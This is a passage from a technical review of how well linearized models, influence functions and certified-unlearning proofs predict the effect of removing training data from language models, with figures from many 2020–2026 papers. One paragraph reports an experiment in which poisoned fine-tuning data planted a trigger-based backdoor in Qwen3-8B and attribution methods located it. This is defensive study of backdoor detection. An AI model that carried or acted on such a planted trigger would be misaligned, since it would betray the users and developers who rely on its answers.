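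These are the most encouraging results for large models, but Li and colleagues divide the error by the whole output, most of which may have been there before fine-tuning. An error of 1% is negligible if fine-tuning changed the output by 50%, but serious if it changed the output by only 2%.

They also ran a harder test of whether training the linearized model predicts the result of real training. For each combination of datasets, they solved the linearized training problem, put the resulting weights into the real network and measured its loss. These estimates were within 5% of the losses after actual fine-tuning. This test is much more relevant to a claim about removed data than an endpoint test is. But if leaving out a dataset changes the loss by 2%, an estimate with an error of 5% may not even show whether the loss goes up or down.

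The earlier *Scalable Fine-tuning from Multiple Data Sources* (2024) also used LoRA. When the weights had moved by 0.05% to 0.25%, it found relative squared errors between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which correspond to errors of about 0.3% to 3% after taking square roots. It linearized around a model that had already been through a first round of training, so less remained for fine-tuning to change.

Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, applied the same measure to a wider range of problems. The average error was 0.4% of the output for robot control tasks learned by reinforcement learning, 1.0% for image classification and 2.4% for a small transformer trained on modular arithmetic. The standard deviation was 2.2 percentage points for arithmetic, almost as large as the average, and for robot control it was larger than the average. With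 that much variation, the error in some cases could be much larger than these averages.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

All of these language-model experiments involve short answers or small updates. Developers of reasoning models train for much longer, on answers that can be thousands of words long. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it writes its own answers to problems in fields such as mathematics and programming, and receives a reward for those that pass an automatic check for correctness.

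Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, examined six publicly released models. They linearized each model around its starting weights, evaluated the linearization at the fine-tuned weights, and computed the KL divergence between the real and linearized predictions.

| Starting model | Fine-tuned model | Method | KL divergence | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
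| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT | 12.73 | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT | 17.95 | 69.5% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | RLVR | 0.06 | 53.8% |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | RLVR | 0.125 | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR | 0.042 | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Polaris-4B-Preview | RLVR | 0.052 | 79.3% |

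Both linearized SFT models are worse approximations than a model that gives every token (a word or part of a word) the same probability. Qwen models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so such a model would have a divergence of at most ln(150,000), or about 11.9 nats, and both linearized models exceed that.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how much fine-tuning changed the models' features. For each layer, they found the main directions in which the activations vary before and after fine-tuning, then averaged the angles between the two sets of directions. The angles were consistently small after RLVR and much larger after SFT. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they computed the kernel on 256 examples. RLVR left most of its entries almost unchanged, while SFT produced larger changes that varied widely.

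The share of unchanged weights does not explain the difference. Fine-tuning left 69.5% of Klear-Reasoner's weights unchanged, a larger share than for DeepScaleR or DeepCoder, yet its linearization error is by far the largest in the table.

RLVR doesn't guarantee linear behaviour either. When Nguyen and colleagues trained only on hard mathematics problems and extended the run from 512 to 2,048 steps, the linear approximation began to break down. The model also started to fail on easier problems it could solve before.

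### Is it the method or the amount of training?

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that RLVR operates in the lazy regime and SFT does not. Their table can't establish this, because the two groups differ in more than the training method. DeepScaleR and DeepCoder both start from DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which was produced by one of the SFT runs. SFT had already turned a base model into a reasoning model before RLVR began, so there was less left to learn. The fairest comparison is between the two models that start from Qwen3-8B-Base, with divergences of 0.042 and 17.95. Even these two differ in data, length of training and probably learning rate.

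A larger update alone could produce a surprisingly large difference. When an update grows in size s but keeps the same direction, the model's scores for possible next tokens change in proportion to s, to first order, and the part of the change that the linearized model misses grows as s². For small differences in scores, the KL divergence grows with the square of the difference, so the divergence between the fine-tuned model and its starting point grows as s², while the divergence between the fine-tuned and linearized models grows as s⁴. Doubling the update multiplies the first divergence by 4 and the second by 16.

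The two models that start from Qwen3-8B-Base differ in linearization error by a factor of about 430. Under the fourth-power rule, an update 4.5 times as large would account for this. The rule is inaccurate for divergences as large as 17.95, so the real factor would be different, but a comparison between a light and a heavy training run is still weak evidence about the training method.

Researchers could separate the two by comparing SFT and RLVR models that have moved equally far from their starting points. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare fine-tuning methods this way in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, using the KL divergence from the starting model as the measure of distance. This divergence rose throughout training when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 300,000 questions with answers but no reasoning.

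The same measurement would show whether the small RLVR errors are small relative to how much training changed the model. If an RLVR model's KL divergence from its starting model is 0.05, a linearization error of 0.05 means that the linearized model is no closer to the fine-tuned model than the starting model is. If the divergence is 5, the same error means that the linearized model captures nearly all of the change. Nguyen and colleagues don't report this divergence. They do find that the real and linearized RLVR models assign closely correlated log-probabilities to tokens, but if training barely changed a model, the starting model's log-probabilities would also correlate closely with the fine-tuned model's.

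### The learning rate

Differences in learning rate can also be mistaken for effects of the training method. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, varied the learning rate while keeping the method fixed. They ran SFT on four language models with a billion parameters each and compared runs at the same training loss. Higher learning rates consistently rotated the features further, measured by the average angle that Nguyen and colleagues used. They also did more damage to the models' general abilities.

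In one of the models, Rofin and colleagues traced this to the first 100 steps of training. Along each step, the features rotate in proportion to the distance travelled, but the loss falls more and more slowly. For example, if a step of size α lowers the loss by 2α − α², a step of 0.25 lowers it by about 0.44 and a step of 1 lowers it by 1. The larger step rotates the features four times as far but lowers the loss only 2.3 times as much. A run with large steps has therefore rotated its features more by the time it reaches any given loss.

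The starting model also affects the linearization error. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and Rofin and colleagues found that the loss has sharper curvature at these late checkpoints. With the same fine-tuning settings, later checkpoints drifted further. Two SFT runs with the same data and learning rate could therefore differ in how linear they are just because pretraining stopped at different points.

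This evidence comes from models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and no formula converts an angle between features into a linearization error. Still, it suggests that "SFT" is too broad a category. Nguyen and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ in their own RLVR experiments, and an SFT run with a similar rate might stay much closer to its linear approximation than the two SFT runs in their table.

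### From one token to a whole answer

Nguyen and colleagues' formula compares next-token predictions, so their figures are most naturally read as per-token averages. For small errors, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the errors in log-probability. A divergence of 0.05 would therefore mean that the linearized model's log-probabilities are typically off by about 0.32, which is a factor of about 1.4 in a token's probability.

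Language models write an answer one token at a time, and these divergences add up. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole answers is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, along answers written by the first model. At 0.05 nats per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens gives

1,000 × 0.05 = 50 nats.

A typical answer from the fine-tuned model would then be about e⁵⁰ (5 × 10²¹) times less likely under the linearized model. Nguyen and colleagues allowed answers of up to 3,072 tokens in their training runs, and the same rate would give about 154 nats at that length. By contrast, a certified-removal guarantee with ε = 0.1 allows a factor of only about 1.1.

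A total KL divergence of 50 nats is too large to guarantee that the two models behave alike, though they may still solve the same problems and refuse the same requests in different words. Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between two models' probabilities for any event to at most √(KL/2). For one token with a divergence of 0.05 nats, the limit is 16 percentage points. For a whole answer with a divergence of 50 nats, the formula gives 500 percentage points, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can't differ by more than 100.

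### Is fine-tuning nearly linear?

Some recent work describes fine-tuning as nearly linear in general. Simon and colleagues write that recent evidence suggests language models are fine-tuned in a "near-linearized regime", and cite Malladi and colleagues as part of that evidence. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026), a fine-tuning methods paper, also treats the linear approximation as empirically supported for pretrained language models.

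In these measurements, the linear approximation often works for classification with good prompts and a few dozen examples per class. For LoRA and adapters on classification tasks, its error is small relative to the size of the output, even in models with 34 billion parameters. The approximation may also work for moderate amounts of RLVR on mathematics and code, but it is hard to be sure without a measure of the total change. It failed for two models that learned to reason through extensive SFT, and it started to fail during long RLVR runs on hard problems.

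Much safety-relevant fine-tuning falls between these cases. When a developer teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, or a customer adapts a chat model with a few thousand conversations, the fine-tuning changes long written answers but involves far less training than making a reasoning model. None of these studies measured the linearization error for such a run.

They also tested the approximation on film reviews, grammar, general language tasks, mathematics and code, rather than on the prompts that matter most for safety, and they mostly reported averages. Dangerous requests are rare in such data, and a model's response to them may depend on features that it hardly uses on the test data. If the divergence is 0.04 nats on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and 10 nats on the remaining one, the average is only 0.05 nats.

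## Do influence functions predict what retraining without the data would do?

In deep networks, influence functions are better at finding training data related to a behaviour than at predicting how the behaviour would change without that data. Methods that differentiate through the whole training run can predict the results of retraining very accurately when the removed data is a small random sample. However, explaining each behaviour this way takes about as much computation as another training run.

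### Where the formula comes from

Let L be the average loss over N training examples and ℓₖ the loss on example k. Subtracting εℓₖ from L gives the example less weight. It has its full weight at ε = 0 and no weight at ε = 1/N. If θ(ε) is the model that training produces for each ε, the derivation takes four steps:

1. Training ends where the gradient is zero, so ∇L(θ(ε)) − ε∇ℓₖ(θ(ε)) = 0. This step assumes convergence. It also needs strong convexity, which rules out any other point with zero gradient.
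2. Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε = 0 gives Hθ′(0) = ∇ℓₖ(θ\*), where θ\* is the trained model and H is the Hessian of L at θ\*.
3. Solving for the rate of change gives θ′(0) = H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ\*). Strong convexity guarantees that H has an inverse.
4. Extending this rate from ε = 0 to ε = 1/N gives θ(1/N) ≈ θ\* + (1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ\*). This step assumes that deleting the example is a small change.

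A developer usually cares about some measurement m of the model, such as the log-probability of refusing a certain request. A second small-change approximation gives the estimated effect on m:

(1/N) ∇m(θ\*)·H⁻¹∇ℓₖ(θ\*).

In the ten-number example, step 4 caused the entire error in the estimate, which was 4.1 instead of 4. For a deep network, the other steps can fail too. As *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains, developers typically stop training modern networks at parameters where the gradient is not zero. At those parameters, H may have no inverse, or the loss may curve downward in some directions.

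### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

To avoid downward curvature, researchers replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix. The Hessian of the loss on one example has two parts:

JᵀCJ + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂yⱼ)∇²fⱼ.

J contains the gradients of the network's outputs, and C contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. The term JᵀCJ comes from the curvature of the loss, and the sum comes from the curvature of the network. The Gauss-Newton matrix G keeps only JᵀCJ, averaged over the training data. For any direction v, vᵀJᵀCJv equals (Jv)ᵀC(Jv), which is never negative because ordinary losses are convex in the outputs. G is therefore positive semi-definite, meaning it has no downward curvature. It is also the exact Hessian of a model linearized around the trained weights instead of the pretrained ones.

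For the two-minimum loss (t² − 1)², the second derivative is 12t² − 4, of which G keeps 8t². Both equal 8 at t = 1, where the model fits the data perfectly. At t = 0.1, the second derivative is −3.88 and G is 0.08. Because G is positive, dividing the gradient by it gives a step towards the minimum at t = 1, but the step is almost 5 long and goes far past it.

G can still be close to zero in some directions, so researchers add a small number λ to its diagonal to make it invertible, which is called damping. With λ = 1, the step from t = 0.1 shrinks to about 0.37. Damping shrinks estimates most in flat directions. If λ is 0.01, an estimate in a direction with curvature 1 falls by about 1%, while an estimate in a direction with curvature 0.0001 falls to about a hundredth of its size. The estimated size of an effect can therefore depend heavily on the researcher's choice of λ.

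For a model with 8 billion parameters, G would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) describes the usual approximation, EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. It builds the layer's part of G from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023).

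### The proximal Bregman response

Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017. Basu, Pope and Feizi then tested them on a wider range of networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deep, wide ones such as ResNet-50, an image classifier. Their accuracy also depended strongly on the penalty on large weights and on which test examples the researchers chose.

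Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the error in influence-function estimates of retraining into five parts. Retraining starts from fresh weights, while the formula starts from the trained ones. Damping holds the weights near their current values. The original training may not have converged, the formula is only a linear approximation, and software solves the resulting equations only approximately. They found that the formula often estimates retraining poorly but estimates a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response, well.

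To define it, let θˢ be the current model, converged or not. The response is the change in the parameters that minimize

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖² − εℓₖ(θ)

as ε increases from zero. Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the output on example i has moved from its current value. If yˢ is the current output and y the new one, then

Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yˢ) − ∇ℓᵢ(yˢ)·(y − yˢ).

For the squared error ½(y − target)², the Bregman divergence is ½(y − yˢ)², where yˢ is the current prediction, so the target drops out. For cross-entropy, it is the KL divergence between the current and new predictions. The minimization therefore makes the model fit example k less well while keeping its predictions on the training data and its weights close to their current values.

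When ε = 0, the current model is already a minimum of this objective, even if its training never converged. Each Dᵢ has zero slope there, so the terms containing the network's curvature vanish and the Hessian is exactly G + λI. The derivation therefore doesn't require a convex training loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, sketches the same argument. The damped formula gives the exact rate of change at ε = 0, but using that rate to predict the effect of a full deletion is still an approximation.

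This quantity measures how the model's behaviour would change if we made it fit this example slightly less well while disturbing its other predictions as little as possible. An auditor might reasonably want to know this, and can use it to find documents worth reading. It doesn't establish that the data caused the behaviour, because a model trained without the data could have learned the same behaviour from other documents. It also doesn't show that data no longer affects a model.

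In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the standard tests, starting with cases where the convexity assumption holds. They raised a different objection to the earlier negative results, suggesting that the validation procedures may cause some of the apparent fragility.

### Differentiating through the training run

Unrolled differentiation avoids the need for a minimum by following the effect of an example through every training step. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the calculation as a recursion. If rₜ is the rate at which the parameters at step t change with ε, then for gradient descent on the full training set

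rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)rₜ + η∇ℓₖ(θₜ).

The last term is the direct effect of giving the example less weight at this step. The other term carries forward the effects of earlier steps, which the curvature of the loss can shrink or amplify.

Suppose the gradient of the example's loss is a constant g along some direction, and the curvature is a constant h. After T steps, the recursion gives (1 − (1 − ηh)ᵀ)g/h, which approaches the influence formula's g/h as training continues. With η = 0.1 and 100 steps, the two agree almost exactly if h is 1. If h is 0.0001, the influence formula gives 10,000g, but the real response is only about 10g, because training stopped before the parameters moved far along such a flat direction. Damping of 0.1 would also give about 10g. This helps explain why damping can improve the estimates, and why the best value depends on how long training lasted.

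*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes this derivative exactly for large models. It fixes the initial weights and the data order, so only the training data can change the result. The method doesn't need a convex loss or converged training, but it needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, although developers can often modify them to meet it. The method also has to replay the original run, which could be impossible if nobody can reproduce that run exactly.

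One replay gives the influence of every training example on one measurement, so an auditor who wants to explain 1,000 answers would need 1,000 replays. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) use fewer replays by running them on weighted combinations of measurements and estimating the individual influences from the results. They tested this on an image classifier and on a language model with 92 million parameters.

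### Many possible retrained models

Because training is random, Mlodozeniec and colleagues study how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce. They prove that, under certain assumptions about training, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation after long training, even if the loss is not convex. Applying the estimated change to each of many trained models gives an approximate sample of retrained models.

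Averaging over training runs can hide an important effect of removing data. In one of their regression experiments, removing a particular training point changed the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between runs. Similarly, removing some data from a fine-tuning set might leave the average refusal rate almost unchanged but cause an occasional run to produce a much less safe model.

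This account gives influence functions a meaning without convexity, but it only describes what retraining tends to produce. A developer with a single model can't use it to show that this model would have been the same without the data. A distributional estimate also doesn't provide the proven bound that certified unlearning requires.

### The linear datamodeling score

The standard test of these methods is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers choose many equal-sized random subsets of the training data and retrain the model without each one in turn. For each subset, they add up the estimated effects of removing its examples to predict the change in some measurement, such as the loss on a test question. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes, usually averaged over many test questions. A score of 1 means the method ranks the subsets perfectly,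 and a score near 0 means it does no better than chance.

Ilyas and Engstrom report that their method scores 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions, when they remove a random 1% of the data. The existing methods they tested did no better than random guessing. For a small image classifier, their method scores 0.96 and the existing methods about 0.25.

A high score doesn't show that a method predicts the size of an effect. If removing three subsets raises the loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, a method that predicts 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 still scores 1. Ilyas and Engstrom provide separate evidence on size by plotting their predicted losses against the true ones. The two match closely without rescaling, which the other methods' predictions need.

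The score is also little evidence of how well a method predicts the effect of removing all the data on one subject. If 100 documents teach a model the same dangerous fact, a random 1% of the training data contains about one of them. A method could score 0.97 on such samples without having to predict what happens when all 100 are removed.

For larger models, the retraining often takes too much compute. Heo and colleagues measured the LDS on GPT-2, where EK-FAC scored highest among the tested methods that can scale to billions of parameters. For models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they instead measured how closely compressed gradients reproduce EK-FAC's rankings. On GPT-2, settings that agreed more closely with EK-FAC also tended to have a higher LDS, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.95 for two measures of agreement. This supports using EK-FAC as a reference for comparing compression methods,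 but it doesn't show how well EK-FAC itself predicts retraining for a 32-billion-parameter model.

### Do the top-ranked examples cause the behaviour?

A more demanding test is to create a behaviour that comes from known training data and check whether the method finds that data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this for four grammatical constructions and for facts about the world. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a construction or supported a fact. They kept the test questions that only the model trained with those sentences answered correctly, and looked at the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores.

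For the models trained on the most data, the best method's top ten results contained the target construction up to 86% of the time for sentences such as "There are few cars", but at most 51% of the time for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself". An ordinary keyword search scored 100% on reflexives. For facts, the best method scored at most 35% in one body of text and 26% in another.

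Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy". The results for facts are harder to interpret, because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy on those facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The models may have learned many of the facts from sentences that the filter missed. Sindlinger and colleagues also used only one random seed per model.

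Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, avoided this uncertainty by using LoRA to teach Qwen3.5-4B the outputs of made-up functions, which the model could have learned only from the fine-tuning documents. When one document taught each fact, EK-FAC ranked that document first about 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, only 45% of its top 50 were correct. The accuracy of TRAK, a method based on a linearized model, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

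Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. The cross-entropy gradient for a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If the model predicts the crucial word of a fact with 99% confidence, that word's gradient is multiplied by 0.01 and can be much smaller than the gradients of less certain words. Removing this factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark, removing the factor also improved results in retraining tests. Only experiments support these changes, because they depart from the derivation, which uses the gradient of the actual training loss.

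In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that influence rankings can find real causes. They trained small language models on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly contained it, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and retrained with the same initial weights and data order. Accuracy always fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The effect was also specific, since removing the sentences selected for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

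Dai and colleagues explicitly interpret their scores as how the trained model responds to reweighting a sentence, not as a direct prediction of what retraining would do. Their experiment supports the scores' ranking but doesn't test whether the scores could have predicted a drop of 12 points instead of 2.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

The same approach worked much less well for refusals in fine-tuned models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, 2026) first studied whether models decline to answer questions that have no known answer. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of training examples predicted to strengthen this behaviour most and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then retrained after deleting these examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their answers. Deletion and extra weight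 had inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, while rewriting changed the behaviour strongly in both directions.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests in OLMo2-7B. The table shows the model's score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A higher score is safer. With the data unchanged, the score was 0.841.

| Change to the examples | "Helpful" examples | "Harmful" examples | Random examples |
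|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Deleting the "helpful" examples should have made the model less safe, and deleting the "harmful" ones should have made it safer. Both deletions gave the same score, and deleting random examples lowered it further. Doubling the weights moved the score opposite to the prediction. Differences of one or two points may be noise, but if so, the examples selected for their large predicted effect had no clear effect.

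In the experiments on unanswerable questions, Luo and colleagues also tried other weights and still found no consistent relationship between the size of the change and its effect, so the group was not necessarily too large for a linear approximation.

The rewriting results show that the rankings contain useful information. Rewriting the "helpful" examples to discourage refusal did far more damage on HarmBench than rewriting random ones the same way, although on another set of harmful requests the scores were nearly equal, at 0.334 and 0.346. But rewriting an answer teaches the model something new, so these results can't show what the model would have done without the original data.

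Dai and colleagues also removed about 2.5% of their data but got much clearer results. One possible reason is that they trained their models from scratch, while Luo and colleagues started from pretrained models that may already have learned when to refuse. If so, removing fine-tuning examples would leave much of that behaviour in place.

### Which counterfactual?

Two methods can also disagree because they estimate different quantities. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identify three choices behind any influence score in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*: how to measure the behaviour, what to do to the training example, and how the model then trains. They tested these choices on a strongly convex image classifier, where they could compute each quantity accurately. Deleting an example and increasing its weight gave different rankings. Rankings based on a single training step were almost unrelated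 to those based on training to a new minimum. A guarantee for one of these quantities therefore doesn't apply to another, even when the loss is convex.

With the three choices fixed, the approximation was less accurate for larger changes to the model, as step 4 of the derivation suggests.

In an experiment with Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on science questions, the way behaviour was measured greatly affected how well TracIn, which compares gradients at several points during training, found poisoned examples. About a tenth of the training examples contained a backdoor, which taught the model to give a wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Of the top-ranked 5% of examples, 57% were poisoned when behaviour was measured by the loss on the whole response, and 95% when it was measured by the model's score for the answer token. Removing the top 10% of the answer-token ranking cut the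 backdoor's success rate from 81% to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions.

This result is useful for safety because retraining confirmed that the selected examples caused most of the behaviour. But the behaviour was unusually easy to trace, since it came entirely from the fine-tuning data and showed up in a single token. A refusal or a blackmail threat can be worded in many ways, so no single token would capture it.

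### From one example to a large group

Influence functions usually estimate the effect of deleting a group of examples by adding up the effects of deleting each one. This can fail badly when the examples are redundant. Suppose a model outputs its single parameter w, and is trained on 50 identical examples with target 1 and a penalty that pulls w towards zero. The total loss is 50·½(w − 1)² + ½w², and training ends at w = 50/51, or about 0.98. The influence formula correctly estimates that deleting one example lowers w by about 0.0004. For deleting all 50, it estimates a drop of about 0.02, but w actually falls to zero, which is 51 times the estimated drop.

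The loss in this example is strongly convex, the model is linear and training has converged, so only the small-change assumption fails. The old curvature still includes the 50 deleted examples, so the estimate changes w too little. Using the curvature of the remaining loss instead gives exactly zero. Certified removal methods are based on the same kind of step.

Deleting a single document may have an effect so small that ordinary variation between training runs hides it. An auditor could then find that removing any one document makes no measurable difference, even though the documents together cause the behaviour.

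Sun and Valaee's method for linearizable models uses the curvature of the remaining data. Its dual form reduces the computation by expressing the parameter change as a weighted sum of the output gradients on the training examples, so the method solves for one weight per training output instead of one value per parameter. For 2,000 images and ten classes, that is 20,000 unknowns, however large the network is. For a language model with 150,000 possible tokens, 1,000 tokens of training text would require 150 million unknowns.

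In experiments on two linearized image classifiers, with between 10% and 90% of the data removed, the estimated parameters stayed close to the retrained ones. The method requires a convex loss, a distance penalty, training that has converged, and output gradients that are linearly independent across the training examples.

Sun and Valaee then tested the estimates on a network that was not linearized. They trained an ordinary network and its linearization side by side on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, and varied the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, the two networks stayed close throughout training, and the estimates matched retraining well. As the penalty weakened, the ordinary network moved away from its linearization, and both the original and dual forms of the influence formula became unreliable. The strong penalty also lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on new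 images.

They suggest that the method could work for fine-tuned models whose weights stay near their pretrained values, but they didn't test one. Their side-by-side comparison would be a sensible check before using the method, because it tests the training path as well as the endpoint. The two heavily fine-tuned reasoning models that Nguyen and colleagues measured would almost certainly fail it.

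## Do proofs of data removal still hold when the loss is not convex?

Some proofs still hold without convexity. Those that use random noise to hide the deleted data can hold for any network, but those that use curvature to show that the retrained model is close by need constants that are very hard to verify for a deep network. The noise reduces accuracy, however, and the experiments that keep most of a large network's accuracy only estimate the distance between models.

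### What ε and δ permit

Practical certificates add a second parameter, δ, to the definition of certified unlearning. For every set S of models, they require

P(removal gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retraining gives a model in S) + δ,

and the same inequality with removal and retraining swapped.

With ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72. If 10% of retraining runs would produce a model with some defect, up to 27% plus δ of removal runs may produce one. Leaving δ aside, an observer who initially thinks removal and retraining are equally likely can become at most 73% sure which one produced the model. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, so the bound guarantees very little.

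δ matters most for rare outcomes. Suppose one retraining run in a million would produce a dangerous model. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the definition permits about 13 removal runs in a million to do so, and most of that allowance comes from δ.

### The Newton step and the gradient it leaves

Guo and colleagues prove their guarantee for linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights. Their loss is the sum of the losses on n training examples plus (λn/2)‖w‖². The method works as follows:

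1. Before training, draw a random vector b and add b·w to the loss.
2. Train to the minimum w\*, where the gradient of the full loss is zero. On the remaining examples, the gradient there is −g, where g is the deleted example's gradient, including its share of the penalty.
3. Take a Newton step to w\* + H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian of the remaining loss at w\*.
4. Bound the gradient u that is left over on the remaining examples, and check that b is random enough to hide it.

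If the curvature were constant, u would be zero. Otherwise its length is at most the change in curvature along the step times the length of the step. Let C be the largest gradient that one example's loss can have, and let γ limit how fast one example's curvature can change. The penalty makes the remaining loss strongly convex with μ = λ(n − 1), so the step is no longer than 2C/(λ(n − 1)). Along it, the curvature changes by at most γ(n − 1) times its length, which gives

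‖u‖ ≤ 4γC²/(λ²(n − 1)).

For logistic regression on inputs of length at most 1, C is 1 and γ is 1/4. With a million examples and λ = 0.01, the leftover gradient is at most 0.01. Since μ is about 10,000, the retrained weights are within 10⁻⁶ of the weights produced by removal, by the inequality d ≤ ‖∇L‖/μ. Making the penalty ten times weaker, with λ = 0.001, loosens this bound by a factor of a thousand, to 10⁻³.

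Even if the model is close to the retrained one, the direction of the leftover gradient u could reveal something about the deleted example. The random vector b hides this, because a model with leftover gradient u exactly minimizes a loss in which the vector was b − u instead of b. To an observer, it looks like a model retrained with slightly different noise. With Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁴, a standard deviation of about 4.4/ε times the bound on ‖u‖ is enough.

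Using noise to hide the difference between removal and retraining also depends on strong convexity. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum for each value of the noise b, so b determines the model. The loss (t² − 1)² has two minima, so removal could end near t = 1 and retraining near t = −1, and the noise would not hide the difference.

The leftover gradients add up over successive removals, and the developer has to retrain once their total exceeds what the noise can mask. Guo and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier of indoor and outdoor scenes, trained on a million images using frozen features from a network trained on public data. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the classifier could handle more than 10,000 removals before retraining. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining, but accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3%. Guo and colleagues state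 that their method does not support non-convex losses.

### Gradient steps instead of a Newton step

A simpler approach is to continue training on the remaining data for a few steps and then add noise to the weights. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, prove that this works for smooth, strongly convex losses. In the ten-number example, deleting the 14 moves the minimum from 5 to 4. With a learning rate of 0.5, each gradient step halves the remaining distance, so the model goes from 5 to 4.5, 4.25 and 4.125. The developer knows how close the model must be to the new minimum after any number of steps, and can scale the noise to that distance.

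Errors don't accumulate as they do with repeated Newton steps, because every removal moves the model back towards the current minimum. But most versions of the method secretly keep the noise-free weights as the starting point for the next removal. The guarantee covers only the published models, so someone who stole the secret weights might learn about the deleted data. For strongly convex losses, a few more gradient steps remove the need for a secret copy.

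If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, Neel and colleagues add a penalty to make it strongly convex, which reduces accuracy. With ten times as much data, the error that removal adds falls by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 100 for a loss that is already strongly convex.

Even in the strongly convex case, certified removal can't be expected to give a more accurate model than retraining. Regehr and colleagues prove that the best achievable error, for the hardest data, is roughly

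1/n + (m/n)² e^(−2ε/(d + 2)),

where m is the number of deleted examples and d the number of parameters. Retraining achieves this with the exponential factor equal to 1. For ε = 1 and 20,000 parameters, the factor is 0.9999, so no method can do noticeably better. The reason to use certified removal is to save computation.

### Damping the Hessian

Damping can also make the Newton step usable in a deep network. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (Guo and Cao, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Zhang and others that adds λ to the diagonal of the Hessian before taking the step. A large enough λ makes the matrix positive definite, so the step is well defined.

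Damping changes the step but not the loss, so the loss still has all its minima. Damping shortens the step most in flat directions, so much of the deleted data's influence can remain there, and the noise has to hide it.

The amount of noise depends on a bound Δ on the distance between the model after the step and the retrained one. The standard formula, for ε up to 1, adds Gaussian noise to each parameter with standard deviation

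σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε.

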